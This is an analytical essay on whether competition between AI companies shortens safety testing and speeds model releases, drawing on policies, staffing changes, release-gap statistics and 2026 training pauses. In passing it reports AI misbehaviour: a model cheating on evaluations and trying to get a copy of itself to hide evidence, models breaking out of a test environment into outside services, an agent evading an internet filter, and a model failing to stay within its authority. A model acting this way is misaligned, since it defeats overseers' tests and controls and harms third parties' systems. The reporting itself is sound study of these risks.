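Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which several commitments depend on competitors. Those commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could double the 2018–2024 rate of AI progress. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

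| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
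| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These conditions resemble the cases in the two-firm example. Anthropic promises to wait when it has a large lead or when its rivals are careful too. It doesn't promise this in a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to cut testing is strongest. Anthropic doesn't specify how many months make a lead "significant". In the example, the threshold was the time a rival could save by cutting its tests.

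Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate opposed to regulation, and security requirements that no company could meet alone.

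Anthropic has a safeguard against using rivals as an excuse to go ahead. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the risk report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination between companies harder. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* answers this kind of criticism by saying that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Both could be right, since a promise with an exit clause can still influence rivals until the company uses the clause. In a repeated game like the one in *Cooperating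 against Catastrophe*, a firm has less reason to pause if it doubts that the other firm will keep to a pause.

Both policies are good evidence that the companies consider rivals when deciding how much caution to require. They are weaker evidence of commercial pressure, because their stated reasons concern risk to the world, not revenue. They also don't show that either company released a model earlier as a result. The competitor commitments set a minimum, and in version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) made it clearer that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The appendix containing the commitments was still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models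 on 30 November.

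## Has safety work been cut, and does cutting it bring a release forward?

In the two-firm race, a company that tested less could release sooner. But if a company keeps the same testing requirements for release, employing fewer safety staff should delay the model, because a smaller team takes longer to finish the tests. Critics of AI companies usually say the opposite, that having fewer safety staff leads to earlier releases.

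Cutting safety staff brings a release forward only if something else changes too. The company may drop some tests or accept results that would once have stopped a release, or the people who would have objected to a launch may leave or lose their say. Even then, the company saves no time unless the release would otherwise have had to wait for testing.

### A worked example

Suppose a full set of safety tests takes 60 tester-weeks, so one person would need 60 weeks to run it. A product task, such as preparing the servers, takes 5 weeks and runs at the same time. The company can release the model when both are finished.

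| Testers | Tests | Testing takes | Product task takes | Release after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all | 6 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 5 | all | 12 weeks | 5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 5 | half | 6 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 10 | half | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 12 | all | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |

Halving the ten-person testing team delays the release by six weeks. If the company also drops half the tests, the release returns to its original date, so the company saves five salaries but no time. If it keeps all ten people and drops half the tests, testing finishes three weeks earlier, but the release moves forward by only one week because the product task isn't finished before then. Hiring two more testers would also bring the release forward by a week without dropping any tests, so a company in a hurry has a reason to expand its testing team.

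The example assumes that the work divides evenly, which isn't always true. If one expert needs two weeks to work out a complicated attack, two experts may not manage it in one. Adding staff then saves less time, and dropping a slow test saves more.

How a company responds to a bad result can affect the release date more than the number of tests it runs. Suppose ten testers run every test and find a fault that takes four weeks to fix and check, moving the release from week 6 to week 10. If an executive overrules the testers, the company gets those four weeks back, four times what it saved by dropping half the tests, and a staff count would not show the change.

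Executives can also choose the launch date first and give testers whatever time is left. Fewer testers then finish fewer tests, and the launch date doesn't change. In the example, five people with a six-week deadline would finish half the tests.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI seems to have fixed the launch date of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, before it tested the model's safety. The launch was the first big chance to use OpenAI's new procedure for testing whether a model could help to cause a catastrophe. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a July 2024 article republished by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The testers then completed the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees,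 who had nonetheless expected the model to pass.

An OpenAI spokesperson said it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough but that the timing had been "squeezed".

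The same person said the team had prepared for the short window by holding dry runs in the weeks before the model was ready and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse the results. The team therefore did more work than the one-week window suggests, but the preparation couldn't give reviewers more time to think about what the tests found.

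In April, the team had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result would have changed the version customers received, but not necessarily the launch date. Testing quickly allowed OpenAI to offer its newest version on the day it had already chosen. The episode is good evidence that a deadline shortened the testing, but much weaker evidence that the shorter testing led to an earlier launch.

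### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources for reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. GPT-4's testers had up to six months, and they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

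A person involved in testing OpenAI's o3 model before its release said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the newspaper's sources named Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with. This is the most direct testimony that commercial pressure shortened a safety testing window, but the sources are anonymous, and testers don't necessarily know why executives chose a release date.

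Some of the complaints were about which tests OpenAI ran. It had committed to specialised tests for misuse, some of which involve fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a dangerous subject to see how much harm someone could do with it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for these tests. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models. If OpenAI did drop these tests for newer models, that could have saved time.

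Another complaint was that OpenAI had tested checkpoints instead of finished models. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and published its methods. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Outsiders had little way to check these claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

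The fall in testing time from six months to a few days probably overstates the change, because OpenAI was still doing GPT-4's post-training during much of those six months. Testers may have had only days with the finished GPT-4 too. The faults that took two months to find are stronger evidence that shorter testing misses problems, because testers using the same methods for one week would probably not have found them.

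OpenAI released o3 five days after the report appeared. OpenAI states in o3's system card that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and found the model below the "High" threshold in all three tracked categories of risk. Such a review depends on the quality of the tests. METR, one of o3's outside evaluators, said it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Testers who are short of time tend to underestimate a model, so it can more easily be rated below a capability threshold even when the threshold hasn't changed.

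### Testing windows after April 2025

METR has published some details of its access to OpenAI's models, which makes it possible to follow one tester over time.

| Model | General release | METR's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | one week, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | April 2025 | "a relatively short time" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | four weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | more than 13 days, including the final checkpoint |

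The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from METR, and the one for GPT-5 from a copy of METR's report in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. METR's window was four times longer for GPT-5 in August than for GPT-4.5 in February, which counts against the idea that testing windows have kept shrinking. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that outside evaluators had received much more access than usual, which let them do a more meaningful evaluation.

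METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol began more than 13 days before the general release, because METR (2026) published its evaluation on 26 June, 13 days before that release. The evaluation doesn't give the exact starting date. OpenAI supplied a version without guard rails as well as the final checkpoint, so the complaint about testing unfinished models doesn't apply here.

OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 went through its "most extensive evaluation period yet". The evaluation combined human attacks on the model with large-scale automated testing, so "extensive" could refer to the amount of testing rather than the number of days. The last 13 days of the window weren't purely OpenAI's choice, because the US government had requested the limited preview, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Such a request can lengthen the window even if a company's attitude to testing stays the same.

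The GPT-5.6 evaluation also shows that a longer testing window does not guarantee a reliable estimate. When METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. Counting those attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. A few more weeks with the same tasks would probably not have solved the problem, because METR needed tests that were harder to cheat on.

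METR's independence was also limited, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions or tone.

Other evaluations don't supply the data missing from this trend. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, but dates them by report. The GPT-4o entry is dated 86 days after the model's launch, and the GPT-5 entry is dated the day the model was released. Neither date shows when METR's access began.

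METR (2025) also announced plans to periodically review the risk from each company as a whole, having previously concentrated on single models. It carried out one such review in February and March 2026 and another from August to October, while still evaluating some individual models. No launch has to wait for a periodic review, so a company gains nothing by hurrying it, and reviewers can look at models that are in use only inside the company. However, a company could release a new model between two reviews before any outsider had examined it.

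### Who left, and who only changed teams

News that a safety team has closed can mean that people resigned, that the company reassigned them, or that fewer people there now do safety work. All three have happened at OpenAI.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to the problem and aimed to solve it within four years, according to Fortune (2024). Because the pledge was based on existing resources, the share would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If its capacity had quadrupled, the pledged amount would have been 5% of the total.

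The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, within days of GPT-4o's launch, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across the company. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's public criticism of OpenAI's priorities.

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. He thought people were "individually giving up", and didn't describe an organised purge. This is one former employee's estimate, but other reports roughly support it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's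 AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* named seven people who had left by May, and Goldman named eight more. Those 15 names are close to the 14 departures that Kokotajlo's figures imply.

OpenAI as a whole was growing quickly during the same period. Obsolete's *End of an Era* gives its total staff as 770 in November 2023 and 1,700 nearly a year later. Combining those totals with Kokotajlo's estimate gives an approximate share:

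| | AGI safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before most of the departures | about 30 | 770 | 3.9% |
| After them | about 16 | 1,700 | 0.9% |

If nobody had left the safety group, its share would still have fallen to 1.8%, because the rest of the company had more than doubled. The growth of other teams explains slightly more of the fall than the departures do. The figures also leave out people who worked on making current products safe, for example by preventing ChatGPT from helping with malware. Kokotajlo himself said such people remained, and some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

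Leike and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman left for a competitor, Anthropic (Fortune, 2024), so the industry lost fewer safety researchers than OpenAI did.

OpenAI's later changes were mostly reorganisations. In October 2024, it disbanded its AGI Readiness team when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned. By April 2025, the head of Preparedness had stepped aside, and Sandhini Agarwal had led the Safety Advisory Group for two months. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised". If staff couldn't tell what the company had promised, outsiders are unlikely to notice if it drops a test.

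In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had disbanded a team created to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

Bigger changes came in the summer of 2026. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke was leaving and that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. OpenAI argued that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions, according to Chen's (2026) Engadget report, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.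 That is possible, but a leader responsible for both research and safety may also find it harder to stop a launch that the research side wants.

Achiam and Agarwal also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had gone by mid-August. Commercial executives were leaving at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and the company's second-in-command among those who left as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Safety staff were part of a wider turnover, so their departures alone can't establish that OpenAI was cutting safety in particular.

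The most disputed change is to OpenAI's Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denies this and explains that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper had described a similar division of work, so the dispute is mainly about whether that counts as disbanding the team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now has an overall view of the risks, although by OpenAI's account Jain should.

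All these figures are for OpenAI and can't be generalized to Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Companies can also move staff into safety work, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

### Did releases speed up afterwards?

If losing safety staff made OpenAI release models faster, the gaps between its releases should have shortened after each event. The table measures these gaps using OpenAI's entries on the list of record-setting models. For each event, it leaves out the gap in which the event happened and compares the gap before that one with the gap after it.

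| Event | Type of change | Last gap before | First gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment dissolved, May 2024 | departures and reorganisation | 34 days | 96 days |
| AGI Readiness disbanded, October 2024 | departure and reorganisation | 122 days | 120 days |
| Preparedness leadership changed, about February 2025 | reorganisation | 96 days | 55 days |
| Mission Alignment disbanded, February 2026 | reorganisation | 56 days | 49 days |
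| Safety merged with research, July 2026 | departure and reorganisation | 49 days | 75 days |

The last figure runs from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and assumes that the newer model counts as a record. Platformer dated the end of the Mission Alignment team only to "recent weeks". If the team ended before 5 February, its row becomes 65 days before and 28 days after.

The gaps lengthened twice, shortened twice and barely changed once. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that faster releases follow safety departures. It can't rule out an influence either, because single gaps vary so much that they could hide a real effect, and the events are too close together to separate their effects.

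The early 2025 change in who supervised OpenAI's safety reviews is the only change followed by a lasting difference in the pace of releases. The next five gaps between releases were each 55 to 65 days, about half the length of the previous three. But OpenAI attributed its more frequent releases at the time to advances in reasoning, which seem a more likely cause than the change in supervision.

Releases probably didn't depend on the work of most of the teams that closed. Superalignment worked on controlling systems that didn't yet exist, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's purpose. Neither was responsible for clearing GPT-4o or GPT-5 for release, so closing them would have removed few tests from the schedule. The Preparedness team did run such tests, so the changes of 2026 are more relevant than the better-known departures of 2024. Splitting its work by subject could speed up launches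 if no one is left to object to a model as a whole, but it could also slow them down because more leaders have to agree.

There is better evidence that faster schedules drove people away. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, later described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date, according to the Sun Journal's copy of the Post article. OpenAI compressed the tests of GPT-4o before Leike resigned, so his departure can't have caused that. In July 2026, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", which had created bigger problems in coordinating safety work, according to Gizmodo. On his account, the reorganisation followed the faster schedule.

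Rushed launches may lead safety staff to resign, and their resignations could in turn speed up later launches, because the people most likely to resign over a rushed launch are also the most likely to object to the next one. OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, according to Fortune's 2024 article on the departures. With fewer safety researchers, the commercial team might win more of those arguments. But nobody has identified a launch that OpenAI would have delayed if the departed staff had stayed.

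### Can automation do the missing work?

OpenAI's main defence of shorter testing is that software now does much of it. In the worked example, five people could match ten if automation did half of the 60 tester-weeks of work. If a more capable model needed twice as many tests, automation would have to do three quarters of the work for the same five people to finish in six weeks. So a smaller team or a shorter window doesn't necessarily mean less testing, but more of the work must be automated as the number of tests rises.

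Outside evaluators have found automation useful too. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards, making far more attempts than a human team could.

The UK's AI Security Institute found ways round GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours. It isn't clear how much of the automated testing OpenAI had finished by then, so this isn't a fair comparison of human and automated testing. But it does suggest that, shortly before a release, outside experts still find weaknesses worth fixing. METR also had to make decisions about GPT-5.6's cheating that software couldn't make.

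If a company uses closely related AI models to check each other, some faults may escape both. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Human testers miss faults too, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as the model.

OpenAI's experience with automating its own research suggests that long tasks still need people. More than half of the tasks that its AI agents completed successfully in four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once, according to Fortune (2026). Those were research tasks, and safety tests may be easier or harder to automate. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. If those experiments produce more models that need checking, automation will add to the testers' work as well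 as reduce it.

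## Do rivals and investors move release dates?

OpenAI had chosen GPT-4o's launch date before it tested the model for safety, so a company can fix a date for reasons unrelated to testing. It takes more evidence to show that the reason was pressure from a rival or an investor. Most of the evidence for such pressure is that some launches came soon after a rival's, or on the same day. But in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all held back models or training runs while their competitors kept releasing, which is the evidence against it.

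### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it took first place on the ECI from OpenAI. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported. He told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT and to delay other projects, including advertising. The Verge then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December because of the competition. OpenAI released it on 11 December.

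Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for launching that week. She added that OpenAI had been working on the model for many months. Her account and The Verge's are more compatible than they seem, because a company can spend months on a model and still change the launch date at the end.

Even if The Verge was right, the change was small. The original date could have been 31 December at the latest, so OpenAI gained at most 20 days. It had released GPT-5.1 on 12 November and went on to release GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, which gives these gaps:

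| Release date of GPT-5.2 | Gap before | Gap after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December (actual) | 29 days | 56 days | 85 days |
| 31 December (latest possible original date) | 49 days | 36 days | 85 days |

OpenAI took days off one gap between releases and added them to the next, so it wasn't developing models any faster. It did gain a better position on the index in December, because Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days instead of up to 43. Three weeks at the top may be worth a great deal to a company that is losing users to Google.

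GPT-5.2 was the last of four major launches in 25 days. xAI had released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, a day before Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Without the reporting on GPT-5.2, this cluster would be weak evidence that the companies were reacting to each other, because it could have happened by chance. If each of the four companies made five major releases a year at random times, the chance that all four would release something in a given 25-day period would be about 0.7%. A year contains nearly fifteen such periods end to end, so the chance of at least one such cluster in a year would be about 10%, and higher still if the period could start on any day.

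### Launches on the same day

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic launched important models on the same day at least twice. On 5 February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic had moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna hours after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

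A simple calculation tests whether this could be coincidence. If two companies have a and b launch days in a year of N working days, and choose them at random, the average number of shared days is:

a × b ÷ N

With 10 launch days each and 250 working days, that is 0.4 a year. When shared days are this rare, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of at least two is:

1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4) = 6%

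(An exact count gives 5.5%.) That is low enough to make coincidence doubtful, but the result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Average shared days | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 launch days each, spread over all working days | 0.4 | 6% |
| 12 launch days each | 0.6 | 11% |
| 10 each, all on Tuesdays and Thursdays | 1.0 | 26% |
| 10 each, also counting launches one working day apart | 1.2 | 34% |
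| 10 each, for any of the six pairs among four companies | 0.4 per pair | 32% |

The weekday matters because companies favour certain days. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on Thursdays, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 on Thursdays. The shared release day in February was a Thursday, and the one in September was a Tuesday. If American companies also prefer to launch mid-morning, California time, two launches on the same day will often come within minutes or hours of each other.

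The last two rows of the table show the effect of choosing cases after the launches. Nobody had decided in advance to watch OpenAI and Anthropic, or to count only launches on the same day. If Google and xAI had launched on the same day, or if OpenAI had launched a day after Anthropic, people would have cited those launches as examples.

TechCrunch's report about the 15 minutes is better evidence than any of these probabilities because it describes a company changing its schedule. But it also shows how little a company can change at that stage. Nobody can train and test a model in a few hours, so whichever company launches second must already have a finished model and can only choose when to release it. It could even delay the release, for example by holding the model for a week to spoil a rival's launch. A shared launch day is therefore a sign of competitive marketing, but it could result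 from either hurrying or waiting.

The two September releases attracted attention mainly because both companies' chief executives had just called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" makes AI's risks worse. Altman joined the call, and both companies were selling new models ten days after the essay was published.

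*Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, said the companies were under pressure to earn a return on huge investments and to compete with low-cost rivals, particularly Chinese ones. Anthropic was also a few weeks from selling shares to the public. The models released that day fit this explanation, because both companies were competing on price. Anthropic claimed that Opus 5.5 matched its flagship Fable on most tasks at a 20% lower price, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna are cheaper, faster versions of GPT-6 Astra. Selling an existing level of capability more cheaply doesn't break a promise to raise capability more slowly, but it does bring in money for the next model. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 despite a gap in its safety evidence. The model often suspected that it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledged makes its behaviour in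 real use harder to predict.

### Models held back in 2026

If rivals alone determined release dates, companies would not hold back models that they could sell. In 2026 they did so repeatedly:

| Decision | Length | Reason | Released meanwhile or next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from general sale | February to June | the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Opus 4.7 and 4.8, then Fable 5 on 9 June |
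| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks in the summer | the Hugging Face break-in, and signs of critical cyber capability | GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | from late September, with no end date announced | an agent in training got round limits on internet access | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
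| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | permanent | the model did not reliably stay within its authority | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Google shelves Gemini 3.5 Pro | permanent | unclear | new Flash models, then Gemini 4 |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, from November to January | higher standards of security and alignment | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

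In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training.

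OpenAI gave the details in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether that work could safely restart. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave it time to attack its own training environments to find weaknesses, and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August according to OpenAI's later account.

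OpenAI wrote that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. Yet GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, exactly the median gap between OpenAI's main releases in 2026. The paused work may not have been on Astra's critical path, in which case the pause didn't delay the launch. Or it was, and without the pause Astra might have come out after 42 days. Release dates alone can't show which happened, so a normal gap doesn't prove that a pause caused no delay.

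OpenAI's autumn pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause did not stop the sale of cheaper models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days after the incident and before the news of the pause.

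The clearest change to a release date involved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model after internal safety tests. It was planned for October, 28 to 58 days after GPT-6 Astra. Customers instead waited 75 days for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was 17 to 47 days longer. The safety tests appear to have worked as a release gate, because OpenAI cancelled a planned launch after the model failed one. The two longest gaps between OpenAI's main releases in 2026 both include an interruption of this sort. The other gap, the 77 days before GPT-5.6, includes the preview that the US government requested.

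Gemini 3.5 Pro is a much harder case to interpret. A company might shelve a model because it is dangerous or because it is no better than what rivals already sell. If the second reason applied, competition would have prevented a release instead of hurrying it. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) attributed Google's loss of ground to some mixture of internal politics, a lack of focus, and attention to other parts of AI, none of which is a safety reason. Without a reliable account of Google's motive, this case shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

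Siegler also listed less flattering explanations for the general lull that summer. Companies might have wanted to cut spending before selling shares, keep out new competitors, or cope with a shortage of computing power. A pause for any of these reasons would not be evidence that a company had resisted commercial pressure. These explanations fit OpenAI's pause poorly, because a company trying to save money or chips would be unlikely to add monitoring that adds a fifth to computing use. Siegler found another sign that rivalry doesn't push every company equally. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were content for others to lead at the frontier. Both companies are large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can profit from frontier AI without leading its development.

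Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos probably cost the most in lost sales. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI's models held first place on the ECI throughout those months, partly because Anthropic's best model was not on general sale. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article on the company's shares. The delay did not drive customers away, though revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale.

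### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model for six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run it) and better alignment (how closely a model's behaviour follows what people intend). He said no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay in January if it isn't enough.

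Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the earlier transfers had no end date. They could therefore slow Anthropic more than the one-time delay of six weeks, because a pretraining team that permanently loses people may take longer over every later model.

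The transfers are the opposite of the cuts that critics describe, and they could even bring releases forward if safety work is delaying them. The transferred staff have plenty to do. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own.

Along with the delay, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Anthropic has also put off full internal use of one frontier model and suspended the public release of new frontier models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Tech Trenches describes that suspension as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic has better filters against misuse.

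Only the suspension can affect release dates immediately. A model whose pretraining starts in January can't reach customers until that run and the later training are complete, so the delay can affect only 2027 release dates. This explains how Anthropic could delay a model and release Fable 5.2 in the same month.

Tech Trenches makes the best case for doubting the whole announcement. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use its chips for post-training anyway, which would make the "delay" an ordinary part of its schedule.

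Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October, the document for investors in its share sale, that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month to guard against theft. This is probably the same delay, although Anthropic has not said so. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in the prospectus of lost revenue and of falling behind competitors. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic most likely did delay something. Amodei also says that outside evaluators with access like an employee's have begun work at Anthropic. They might be able to check the January date, which the public can't.

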